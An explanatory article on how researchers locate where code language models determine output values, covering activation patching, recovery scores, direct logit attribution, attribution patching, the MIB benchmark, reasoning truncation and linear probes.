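# Locating where code language models determine output values

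## What it means for a model to determine a value

A code language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and source code to predict what comes next. Given a function and a call to it, the model can often give the call's return value without running the code. It computes this value with the same vector arithmetic that produces the rest of its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour) try to find which part of that arithmetic determines the value.

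### Two tasks and one example

In output prediction, a model states what a given program returns or prints without running it. The other task is to finish a test by supplying the value that a piece of code should produce. The short function below illustrates both tasks. It follows the pattern of the snippets that Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues wrote to study misleading comments and names (*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, 2026).

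```python
# Check whether n is even
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

Dividing 4 by 2 leaves no remainder, so `compute(4)` returns `True`. The output prediction prompt asks for that result, while the testing prompt ends with `assert compute(4) ==` and the model writes what follows. A Python `assert` statement raises an error when its condition is false, and programmers use it in unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of code. In *Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) divide an assertion into the actual value (here `compute(4)`), the expected value (`True`) and the function that compares the two. Their examples are in Java, but the division also fits Python. Language models usually contribute to testing through assertions, which appear in 56 of the 83 studies covered by the review *LLM-Based Test Oracles*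 (2026).

The two prompts can look almost identical. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, pose output prediction as an assertion with the right-hand side missing. But the standards of correctness differ. Running the program settles whether an output prediction is right, whereas an expected value is supposed to record what the code ought to return. If the comment above `compute` contained the word "odd", `compute(4)` would still return `True`, but a tester who trusted the comment could reasonably write `False` and let the test fail. Abdelsalam and colleagues note that neither the comment nor the body is authoritative by itself, although they score both tasks against execution. In practice, tests can blur this distinction. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which tests written by language models tended to capture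 what the code did rather than what its author intended.

### How often models get the value right

CRUXEval contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. When Gu and colleagues published it, GPT-4 gave the right output for 63% of them directly and for 81% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Some of the failures were on very simple code. One function strips trailing "a"s from a string and then trailing "e"s. For "xxxxaaee" the correct result is "xxxxaa", because the string has no trailing "a"s until the "e"s are removed. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", the result of stripping in the opposite order.

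Training data make a large difference to how well a model predicts a program's output. *CWM* (2025), the paper on Meta's Code World Model, compares 8-billion-parameter models that differ only in the mix of data for their last trillion training tokens. Adding execution traces, which list a program's local variables line by line as it runs, raised output prediction accuracy on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. It barely changed the models' success rate at repairing real repositories (18.6% without traces, 18.4% with them).

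More recent models do much better on CRUXEval-like material, at least when they can reason in writing. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 harder cases, most of them from programming contests. The best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, got 93.0% right on the shorter executions and 77.0% on the longer ones. With reasoning set to the provider's minimum, the same model got 46.2% and 32.9%. Accuracy also depends on program complexity. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) reports that output prediction dropped by an average of 36.16% from its simpler problems to its more complex ones, and every CRUXEval program it used fell in the simpler group.

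The low, direct-answer figures are the relevant ones for locating a value, because a model that answers at once has to do all the computation internally before the first token of the answer. A model that reasons in writing puts intermediate values into its text, where anyone can see them.

None of these scores shows where a value came from. A model could correctly answer `True` for `compute(4)` by working out the remainder and comparing it with 0, by ignoring the body and applying the word "even" to 4, or by favouring `True` at the end of an assertion. Changing the comment to "odd" helps, because the body and the comment then call for different answers. But the answer shows only whether the model followed the body or the comment, not where in the model or by what steps it determined the value.

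Changes in accuracy are hard to interpret for the same reason. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, start from the fact that models can answer differently when the same computation is written as a loop and as a sequence of plain statements. The difference in score shows that the model's processing diverges at some stage, but not which one. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gives an example from arithmetic. The model Ouro-1.4B can run its stack of layers up to four times, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rises from 6.5% after one pass to 23% after four. Nearly all of the gain comes with the second pass, which also improves the model's results on benchmarks that involve no arithmetic, so the gain may not come from extra steps of calculation.

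### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary (128,256 entries for CWM). In the running example, `compute`, `(` and `4` might each be one token. The model turns every token into a vector of several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32.

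A layer does not overwrite the vector at a token position; it adds to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only way information moves between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. Heads never draw on later tokens, so the `4` in the assertion cannot influence the vectors of the comment above `compute`, though the comment can influence everything after it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a wide layer of simple units, called neurons, and back to its original size.

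In the prompt ending in `assert compute(4) ==`, the `4`, the `%` and the `0` all come before the final `==`, so whatever they contribute to the answer must reach that last position through attention, either directly or through intermediate positions. Those intermediate positions are a large part of what researchers look for.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. The results are the logits, raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. The software picks a token, usually a high-scoring one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token. The readout position is the last position before the value, where the model predicts the value's first token. In most work on this subject, a site is one layer at one token position. Even a 40-token prompt has 1,120 sites in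 a 28-layer model.

### Why experimenters prefer one-token answers

A value that spans several tokens is harder to locate because the model writes one token at a time. Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token, so if a function returns 17, the model predicts the 7 only after the 1 is in the text. The value then has two readout positions, and at the second, part of the answer is already in the prompt. Chen, Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by using only programs whose answer is a single digit. This also gives them the same ten candidates in every model and prevents differences in answer length from affecting comparisons between layers. `True` and `False` are convenient for similar reasons, since each is usually one token.

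With two such candidates, the natural measure is the difference between their logits. If w(True) and w(False) are the matching rows of the output matrix and x is the final vector at the readout position, then

logit(True) − logit(False) = (w(True) − w(False)) · x

so only one direction in x matters for the choice between them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) makes the same observation: when there are two possible answers, a model's own readout can use nothing but the difference between the two rows.

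The logit difference can also reveal effects that don't change the written answer. Suppose `True` leads `False` by 2.5 before an experimenter alters some internal state and by 0.5 afterwards. The model writes `True` both times, but the alteration has removed most of the lead. However, the measure ignores every other token, so if an intervention narrowed the gap while a third token, such as `1`, overtook both, it would show only the narrower gap. Another limitation is that findings about single digits and Booleans cover only a small part of output prediction, since CRUXEval's functions mostly manipulate strings, lists and dictionaries.

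### Four claims behind "the value is determined here"

The claim that layer 18 at the final `==` determines the value of `compute(4)` could mean several things. It could mean that the value can be read from that site, that changing the site changes the output, that the model cannot produce the output without the site, or that the model computes the value there instead of copying it from somewhere else. These claims are logically distinct, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

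Reading is the easiest to establish. An experimenter collects the vectors at a site for many prompts and trains a simple classifier to recover the correct answer from them. Chen, Guo and colleagues did this at every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On average, the answer became readable 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before the model's remaining layers could produce it from the same vector with the code removed. An outside classifier can therefore find an answer that the model cannot yet use. A readable quantity need not even reflect anything the model has learned. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) recovered intermediate results of a calculation from small transformers before any training, in some cases nearly as well as after it.

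Showing that changing a site changes the output requires an intervention. Abdelsalam and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on two versions of a snippet, one with "even" in the comment and one with "odd", and copied the internal state at a single site from the "odd" run into the "even" run (activation patching). Copying the state at the comment's changed word had a strong effect in the early layers, as one would expect. In later layers, copying the state at the token `0` from the parity check also had a strong effect, pushing the model towards `False`. Because the `0` is identical in both prompts, its vector must contain information from the comment by that depth. This result shows that the site can change the answer, but not that the value was determined there. Replacing the last layer's state at the readout position, for example, always replaces the answer, wherever the value was determined, because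 the logits are computed from that vector alone.

Removing a site tests whether the output needs it. Darade and Thorat trained ten-layer transformers from scratch to report one digit of a number in a given base; for the number 255, base 16 and digit position 0, the answer is 15. The models were right 99.83% of the time. When the researchers blocked the answer positions in all layers from attending to the token that specifies the digit position, accuracy fell to 32.06%. These tiny models handle only digits, not code, but larger models show a comparable dependence. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which disabling a small set of MLP neurons, mainly in the middle and later layers, badly damaged a language model's arithmetic but left many of its other abilities largely intact.

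A site can influence the output without being necessary for it. If a model carries the same information along two routes, changing either one may shift the answer even though the model can do without it. A site can also be necessary without containing the value. In Darade and Thorat's models, a classifier could recover a quotient, a natural intermediate step of the calculation, from the token whose removal did the damage. But when they replaced what the answer positions received from that token, the answer changed only if the replacement came from a prompt with a different digit position. Replacements from prompts with a different number or base had no effect, although either difference would have changed the quotient. The answer positions were therefore using the digit position from that token rather than the quotient.

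The last distinction is between computing a value and copying it. If a function contains `flag = True` and returns `flag`, the value is in the source code, and the model only has to copy it to the readout position. `compute(4)` is different, since `True` appears nowhere in the code. Even so, reading `True` at the final `==` with a classifier does not prove that the model computed it, because the classifier may be relying on the `4`. Merin found that a digit from the question leaves a trace at the last prompt token in all four models he tested, as did every other token he varied, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A classifier that can tell which digit is between the brackets can answer `True` for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 even if the model has not computed parity.

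Merin calculates how accurate a classifier could be from copies of the inputs alone, and counts only accuracy above that baseline. No classifier can exceed the baseline for a function of one digit, so he varies two operands together. He also gives an example outside code where the value cannot be a copy. When asked for the capital of the country where a certain city lies, Qwen2.5-7B must infer the country from the city, because the prompt never names the country, and the model never writes it. Replacing the internal state at the city's name changed the capital the model gave, and so did replacing only the part of that state that encodes the country. The country could also be read from the state at the last token of the prompt, with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole state there had no effect on the answer.

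## Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal vectors with one computed on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the method.

### The procedure

The experimenter starts with two prompts that differ in one token. For the running example, one prompt has the comment "Check whether n is even" and the other "Check whether n is odd". Both continue with the same function and end in `assert compute(4) ==`. If the tokenizer turns each of the two words into a single token, the prompts have the same length, and every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The experimenter also chooses two candidate values, here `True` and `False`, and measures the model's preference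 between them at the readout position:

m = logit(True) − logit(False)

The rest is mechanical.

1. Run the model on the "even" prompt (the source run). Store the residual stream vector at every layer and token position, and record m_source.
2. Run the model on the "odd" prompt (the destination run) and record m_destination.
3. Run the "odd" prompt again, but overwrite the vector at one site with the stored vector from the same site in the source run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual, and record m_patched.
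4. Repeat step 3 for the other sites, one at a time, always starting from an unaltered destination run.

Suppose the site is layer 10 at the `0` in `n % 2 == 0`. Up to layer 10, the model processes the "odd" prompt normally at every position. From layer 11 on, the `0` position continues from the pasted vector, and later positions can read from it through attention. The readout position keeps any information it had already received from the comment by layer 10. The patched run therefore mixes the two runs, and its output usually lies between theirs.

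Positions before the changed word don't need testing, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so their vectors are identical in both runs. If the changed word is the sixth of 40 tokens, 35 positions remain, and testing each one at every layer of a 28-layer model takes 35 × 28 = 980 patched runs.

Patching can only detect sites that process the difference between the two prompts. Changing "even" to "odd" finds sites that process the comment, changing the `0` in the body to `1` finds those that process the comparison, and changing the argument from `4` to `5` finds those that process the input. Each edit could switch the model's output from `True` to `False`, but a site that matters for one may not matter for another. None of them will reveal a site that only helps the model predict that a Boolean comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt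 "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, and pairing it with the same sentence in Italian isolates the language.

### The recovery score

To compare sites and prompt pairs, researchers express the effect of a patch as a share of the original difference between the runs:

R = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination)

In an invented example, the "odd" prompt gives m_destination = −2.0, the "even" prompt gives m_source = 3.0, and the patched run gives m_patched = 0.6. The patch moves m by 2.6 of the 5.0 between the two prompts, so R = 0.52. Before the patch, the model assigns `False` about 7.4 times the probability of `True`. After it, the model assigns `True` about 1.8 times the probability of `False`.

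Scores at different sites need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.52 does not mean that 52% of the value is at that site. If the same information passes through the `0` and then through a later token, patching either one can recover most of the difference. The score can also exceed 1 when a patch overshoots, or fall below 0 when it pushes the output away from the source run's answer.

R can also be misleading when its denominator is small. Suppose another pair gives m_destination = −0.02, m_source = 0.03 and m_patched = 0.02. Then R = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, which is higher than 0.52 even though the patch moved the logit difference by only 0.04, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by about 4%. The source and destination runs differ by only 0.05, so the changed token hardly affected the model's preference and there is almost no effect to locate.

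Such pairs can easily enter a dataset. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair of snippets if at least one of their four models gave the intended wrong answer on the conflicting version, so the conflict may have barely affected the other models. They therefore checked their results after dropping runs with a gap of less than 0.10 logits, and repeated the check with cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.25. The invented pair above would be dropped at the 0.10 cut-off.

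### Where a high score is guaranteed

Some scores follow from the design of the experiment. Before the first layer, each position holds only the vector for its own token, so the two runs differ only at the changed word. Pasting that vector turns the destination run into the source run, so R is exactly 1. Pasting the last layer's vector at the readout position also gives exactly 1, because the logits depend only on that vector. A transformer with random weights would also produce both results, as long as its two runs differed.

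Two other scores must be 0. Patching the changed word after the last layer has no effect because no attention layers remain to move information from the comment to the readout position. Patching the readout position before the first layer also changes nothing, since it holds the same token vector in both runs.

So the score at the changed word has to fall from 1 to 0 somewhere across the layers, while the score at the readout position has to rise from 0 to 1. These start and end values are the same for any model, but the layers at which the scores change show roughly when the information leaves the comment and when it reaches the end of the prompt.

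The scores at tokens between the changed region and the readout position are the most useful for locating a value, because they are not fixed in advance. Any effect there must come from information that attention brought in. In the output prediction experiments of Abdelsalam and colleagues, the median best score was 1.01 at the changed region, 1.00 at the readout position and 0.52 at carrier tokens. The first two scores mostly confirm that the patching code works. The 0.52 is a finding, but it is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted a token as a carrier only if it scored at least 0.3, and then took the best score over all layers. A typical token in the prompt has much less effect.

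### Patching in both directions

The experimenter can also paste from the "odd" run into the "even" run and score the patch with the same formula. With m_destination = 3.0 and m_source = −2.0, a patch that lowers m to 1.5 scores (1.5 − 3.0) / (−2.0 − 3.0) = 0.3. This score need not match the 0.52 for the same site in the other direction.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why patching in opposite directions can give different results. They call the prompt that produces the behaviour under study "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Pasting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a site is enough to restore the behaviour. Pasting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on what that site normally contains.

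If a late component raises `True` only when two earlier heads both send it the right signal, denoising one head at a time misses both. Both signals are wrong in the corrupted run, so restoring one has no effect. Noising finds both heads, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If one correct signal is enough, denoising finds both heads and noising finds neither, because the intact head still sends the right signal. An experimenter who patches in only one direction could therefore miss heads that contribute to the output.

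In denoising, an activation patched in from a late layer also carries the results of all the earlier computation that fed into it. In a toy example from the same guide, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Patching only the neuron's output into a run on random words restores "Prize", even though the head and both words remain corrupted. Similarly, a high score at layer 20 may mean only that the model had computed the value by that layer.

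For misleading comments, which prompt is called "clean" is a matter of convention, because both prompts contain valid programs with a definite result. Abdelsalam and colleagues patched in both directions and found similar score strengths and layers.

### The choice of metric

The logit difference is the usual choice for m, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when metrics disagree. Each component adds to the residual stream, and its contribution shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. The effect of that shift on a probability depends on the starting logit difference. With only two candidates, raising m from −1 to 1 lifts the probability of `True` from 27% to 73%, while raising m from 4 to 6 lifts the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%, so the same contribution can look decisive or negligible. The log probability behaves better, but it also levels off once the correct answer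 is well ahead.

Accuracy is even cruder, because it changes only when a patch flips the written answer. In the first numerical example, a patch that moved m from −2.0 to −0.1 would score 0.38 but leave accuracy unchanged.

But the logit difference has its own weakness, because a patch can raise it just by disrupting the run. If a patch in that example wiped out the model's preference, m would go from −2.0 to 0, for a score of 0.40. That would pass the 0.3 threshold for carrier tokens, even though the patch had delivered no evidence for `True`. The two logits should therefore be checked separately. If the logit of `True` rises, the patch has probably delivered evidence for it, but if only the logit of `False` falls, the patch may just have disrupted the run.

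### Why code makes aligned pairs hard to build

The new words must take up the same number of tokens as the words they replace, or every later position shifts and the stored vectors no longer match. This is harder to arrange in code than in English prose, where an experimenter can often swap one name for another. An edit can replace "even" with "odd", for example, but not with "divisible by three". Abdelsalam and colleagues needed edits that kept their length under the tokenizers of all four models. When an edit covered several neighbouring tokens, they patched those tokens together as one unit.

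The edited program must also still run. Replacing `==` with `!=` in the body of `compute` produces a valid function with the opposite result, but replacing it with `=` produces a syntax error. Many differences that matter in programming also can't be captured by changing a single token. For example, a loop and its unrolled equivalent differ in length and structure, so there is no natural way to match their token positions.

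The answer must also be a single token, because m compares two single tokens. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, excludes Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 from its arithmetic task because those models split numbers into single digits. Tokenizers can also merge symbols that a programmer would regard as separate. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) studies how CodeLlama-7B closes nested calls such as `print(str(1`. The model writes the two missing parentheses as one token, `))`, so a single prediction determines how many parentheses it writes. The natural rival to `))` is then `)`, and the logit difference between them filters out components that favour closing parentheses in general.

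These constraints explain why the datasets are small and the programs short. Abdelsalam and colleagues built 45 sets of three snippets, and they doubt that the design carries over directly to larger files or to conflicts spread across several functions. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) object more generally that path patching and similar methods need a lot of computation and often depend on carefully designed inputs. They use a parser to extract comparable completion tasks from real Java files, including Boolean, string and number literals, and study the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of code models. These tasks are far more varied, but they don't come in matched pairs, so there is no source run to copy activations from.

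### From sites to heads and MLPs

A patch to the residual stream replaces everything the model has accumulated at one position up to one layer. To find out which part of that total matters, researchers use the fact that the total is a sum. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in a survey of the field, and again leaving out the rescaling steps, the final vector at a position is

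x(final) = token embedding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

An experimenter can replace one term of this sum, the output of one head or one MLP block, using the same steps as before. A score of 1 is no longer guaranteed, because no single head has to account for the whole difference. The number of runs grows quickly at this level. StarCoder2-3B has 720 attention heads, so testing each one at each of 40 positions takes 28,800 patched runs, and the 15B version has 1,920 heads. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components only where patching the stream has an effect.

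Patching a head does not show how its output reaches the answer. Suppose head A, in a middle layer, brings the word "even" from the comment to the readout position, and an MLP block B in a later layer also affects the answer. A might act only through B. Or A might raise the score of `True` directly, while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the result. Ordinary patching of A and B does not distinguish the two cases, because replacing A's output changes the input of everything downstream.

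Path patching separates component A's direct effect on the metric m from its effects through other components, such as B. The experimenter gives A's source-run output to one chosen receiver, while every other component still receives A's destination-run output. If the receiver is the final readout and m changes, A has a direct effect. If m changes only when the receiver is B, the effect runs through B. There are many more possible paths than components, so researchers usually leave path patching until the end, when they have a short list of components to test.

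### Direct logit attribution and the loop keywords

The same sum allows a measurement that takes much less compute and needs no second prompt. Apart from the last rescaling step, the logits are a linear function of the final vector, so each component's output contributes separately to each logit. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the formula for a single head and a single token.

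 For the choice between two candidates, the formula in that 2024 paper becomes

contribution of head h = (w(True) − w(False)) · output of h

where w(True) and w(False) are, as before, the output matrix's vectors for the two tokens. This is direct logit attribution. One ordinary run gives a figure for every head and MLP block at the readout position. But the figure covers only what a component adds straight to the logits. A head that moves "even" from the comment to the `0` gets no credit, however much the answer depends on it.

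Miller and colleagues used this approach on CodeLlama-7B and found that a few heads dominated the choice between closing parentheses. Two of them, in layers 27 and 30, attend mainly to the innermost call that is still open. The layer 30 head promotes the correct number of parentheses whether two, three or four are missing. The layer 27 head always promotes `))`, which helps when two are missing and hurts otherwise. A large contribution on one set of prompts can therefore come from a head that does not solve the task in general.

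The method is only observational, so a natural next step is to patch the heads it ranks highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* (2026) did this for the Python keywords `break` and `continue` in Gemma-2 2B. For `break`, patching the top five heads together recovered 25.4% of the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, over 100 randomly paired prompts (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 34.1%). These heads clearly contribute, but the remaining gap, about three quarters of the total, must depend on other components or on interactions with them.

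For `continue`, the same procedure recovered an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. The small change came from the logit of `break`, while the logit of `continue` was not suppressed. This is the ambiguity described above, and it is visible only in the separate logits. The two keywords appear in similar places in a program, yet a ranking method that found relevant heads for one largely failed for the other. Neither keyword is an expected value, but the result is a reason not to assume that the same heads are behind `True` and `False`.

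### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the result of a patch without carrying it out. Let a be an activation in the destination run and δ the difference between its source-run value and a. The true effect of the patch is m(a + δ) − m(a). The estimate is

estimated effect = gradient of m with respect to a · δ

The gradient is the rate at which m changes as each number in a changes. A single backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes it for all components at once. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass can therefore substitute for thousands of patched runs.

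The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate from a to a + δ. As a simple example, suppose m = a², with a = 1 and δ = 2. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) correct for this by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example that term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, exactly the shortfall, but in a real network higher-order errors remain.

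The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also serves as a reliability score. A score near 0 means the simple estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1, as in the example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then screen all components with little compute and correct only the estimates that look unreliable. Each correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass.

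Zhang and Wang found that the error in attribution patching comes mainly from the network downstream of the patched component, rather than from the component itself, such as a neuron whose response levels off. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. On Llama-3.1-8B, splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

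### What the MIB benchmark found

An accurate estimate for each component does not guarantee that the highest-ranked components together explain the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues tested this in MIB (short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark). Each method ranks the connections, or edges, between a model's components. The benchmark then keeps only the top-ranked edges, replaces the rest with activations from a counterfactual prompt, and checks how much of the model's preference survives. The measure has the same form as the recovery score:

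faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here "circuit" means the edges that remain intact, and "empty" means that no edges do. To avoid favouring a particular circuit size, the benchmark calculates faithfulness for sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and averages how far the scores are from 1, so a perfect method would score 0. The table shows some of the results. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

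| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

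The best method on average was attribution patching of edges with integrated gradients, which combines gradients from several points between the two prompts instead of one. Its lead over plain attribution patching was not uniform. On a set of difficult school science questions, for example, the plain version scored 0.18 for Llama-3.1 8B and the integrated-gradients version scored 0.22. Ranking whole components did worse than ranking edges, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, including useless ones.

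Exact patching measures the effect that the other methods only estimate, yet surprisingly it came first only for GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known circuit for the name task, so they could check the rankings directly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, while the best method scored 0.81. They suggest that exact patching's long running time, which forced them to use fewer examples, may partly explain its low score. A deeper problem is that it tests every edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Attribution patching has the same problem, so this cannot fully explain why exact patching did worse.

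The second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding which directions in the vector at a site encode a particular intermediate quantity. The most successful method, distributed alignment search, learns those directions from a hypothesis about the algorithm. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained without such a hypothesis to split activations into interpretable parts. Their features did no better than the vector's original dimensions.

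One hypothesis was that models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. If so, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases at the best layer. Either the method isolates the carry imperfectly, or the model does not add exactly this way. None of MIB's tasks involves code, and its arithmetic results for locating circuits come only from Llama-3.1 8B. The methods may therefore rank differently when used to locate where a model determines the expected value of an assertion.

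## Truncation experiments: what is settled at a given point

A truncation experiment can start from a single program, whereas activation patching usually compares two prompts that match token for token. The experimenter cuts something off at a chosen point and checks whether the model still outputs the value. The program below follows the pattern that Chen and colleagues used in *From Brewing into Resolution*.

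```python
def add_two(x):
    return x + 2

result = add_two(3)
# The value of result is "
```

The next token should be `5`. An experimenter can make three kinds of cut, which support different conclusions. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the experimenter can stop that text partway and force an answer. The experimenter can also delete the program but keep the model's hidden state (the residual stream vector after one layer) at the final quotation mark, or discard the layers above that vector and read the answer directly from it.

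| What the experimenter removes | What can still contribute | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the written reasoning | The program, the text so far and every layer | The model needs no further text |
| The program | One hidden state and the layers above it | Those layers can produce the answer from that state |
| The layers above | One hidden state and an outside readout | The readout can extract the answer from that state |

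### Ending the written reasoning early

Most experiments that cut written reasoning short use mathematics problems, and there is little evidence on code. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) includes one test on output prediction, which ran Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on CRUXEval. To force an answer, the researchers appended a "Final Answer" heading to the unfinished reasoning and let the model write at most 24 more tokens. With simple truncation, the two models together got 29.2% of the outputs right using up to 20% of the usual tokens, 36.8% using up to 40%, 45.0% using up to 60% and 48.6% using up to 80%.

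For many functions, the model could not yet give the right answer when the text was cut off. The point at which it can answer correctly also seems to differ between functions. Lee and colleagues tried a rule that stops when the forced answer has stayed the same for a while and gives up when it keeps changing. With a limit of 40% of the tokens, this rule reached 44.7%, compared with 36.8% for cutting every text at a fixed point.

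However, an answer that has stopped changing may still be wrong. On mathematics problems that the models would have solved with their full reasoning, the rule stopped on a wrong answer 36% of the time at a lenient setting and 19% at a strict one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between answering correctly when asked at one point in the reasoning and staying correct at every later point.

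Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, truncated stored reasoning on 866 Python tasks. Keeping only the first half caused no statistically significant loss of correctness. But the answer was a whole program or a bug fix, and Qwen3-32B wrote it from the retained text with reasoning switched off. Reasoning also added little on HumanEval Pro, a set of function-writing tasks. The model solved 71.1% of these with no reasoning text, in a separate set of runs. Given traces from its own reasoning mode, it solved 72.0% with the first quarter, 74.2% with the first half and 76.8% with the whole trace, so half the trace gave about half of the 5.7-point gain.

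A correct forced answer does not prove that the model had the value before the cut. The program is still in the prompt, so the model may compute the value only when asked for it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that a forced answer can draw on activations from all layers over all the earlier text, and that the model runs a few more forward passes before the answer appears. Only the improvement over an answer given with no reasoning can therefore be attributed to the retained reasoning.

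Wrong forced answers are ambiguous too. *ThinkLess* (2025) found that most of the accuracy lost to early cuts came from missing or malformed final answers, and that correcting the format by hand recovered much of it. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that incomplete reasoning can lead to worse results than no reasoning, perhaps because it leaves variables declared but never resolved. Cuts did less harm when the reasoning was written as code than when it was in prose. The cut may also fail to stop the reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker that normally ends a model's thinking and found that the model sometimes kept reasoning in the space for the answer. Lee and colleagues' 24-token limit leaves little room for this.

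Studies of tasks other than code disagree about how early models form their answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) takes the position stated in its title. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 5% of the trials that ended correctly already had the correct answer after the first reasoning step.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained linear classifiers to recover variable values from a model's hidden states at every layer and token, using problems such as `A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?`. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best classifier recovered B for 50.5% of the problems and A, which depends on B, for only 17.9%. During the written solution, both figures rose to nearly 100%. The activation patching results were consistent with this, since replacing states in the written steps often changed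 the final answer, while replacing states in the problem statement had little effect. But the prompt contained three worked solutions, which encouraged the model to do the calculation in the written steps. Chen and colleagues studied the opposite situation, where the next token has to be the answer.

### Reading a layer without the layers above it

Researchers call a linear classifier of this kind a linear probe. For a hidden state h, it computes

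probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

where W has one row for each candidate answer, and training sets W and b. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer, on programs that they did not use in the evaluation. Their probes choose between the ten digits and an eleventh option, "no single digit", which the probes learn from programs with longer answers. Without this option, a probe would have to name a digit even at layers that contain no usable information about the answer.

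The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final rescaling and output matrix directly to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers. It therefore recovers an answer only if the state already represents that answer in roughly the form the output step uses. A trained probe can learn to read other forms, so it may succeed at earlier layers.

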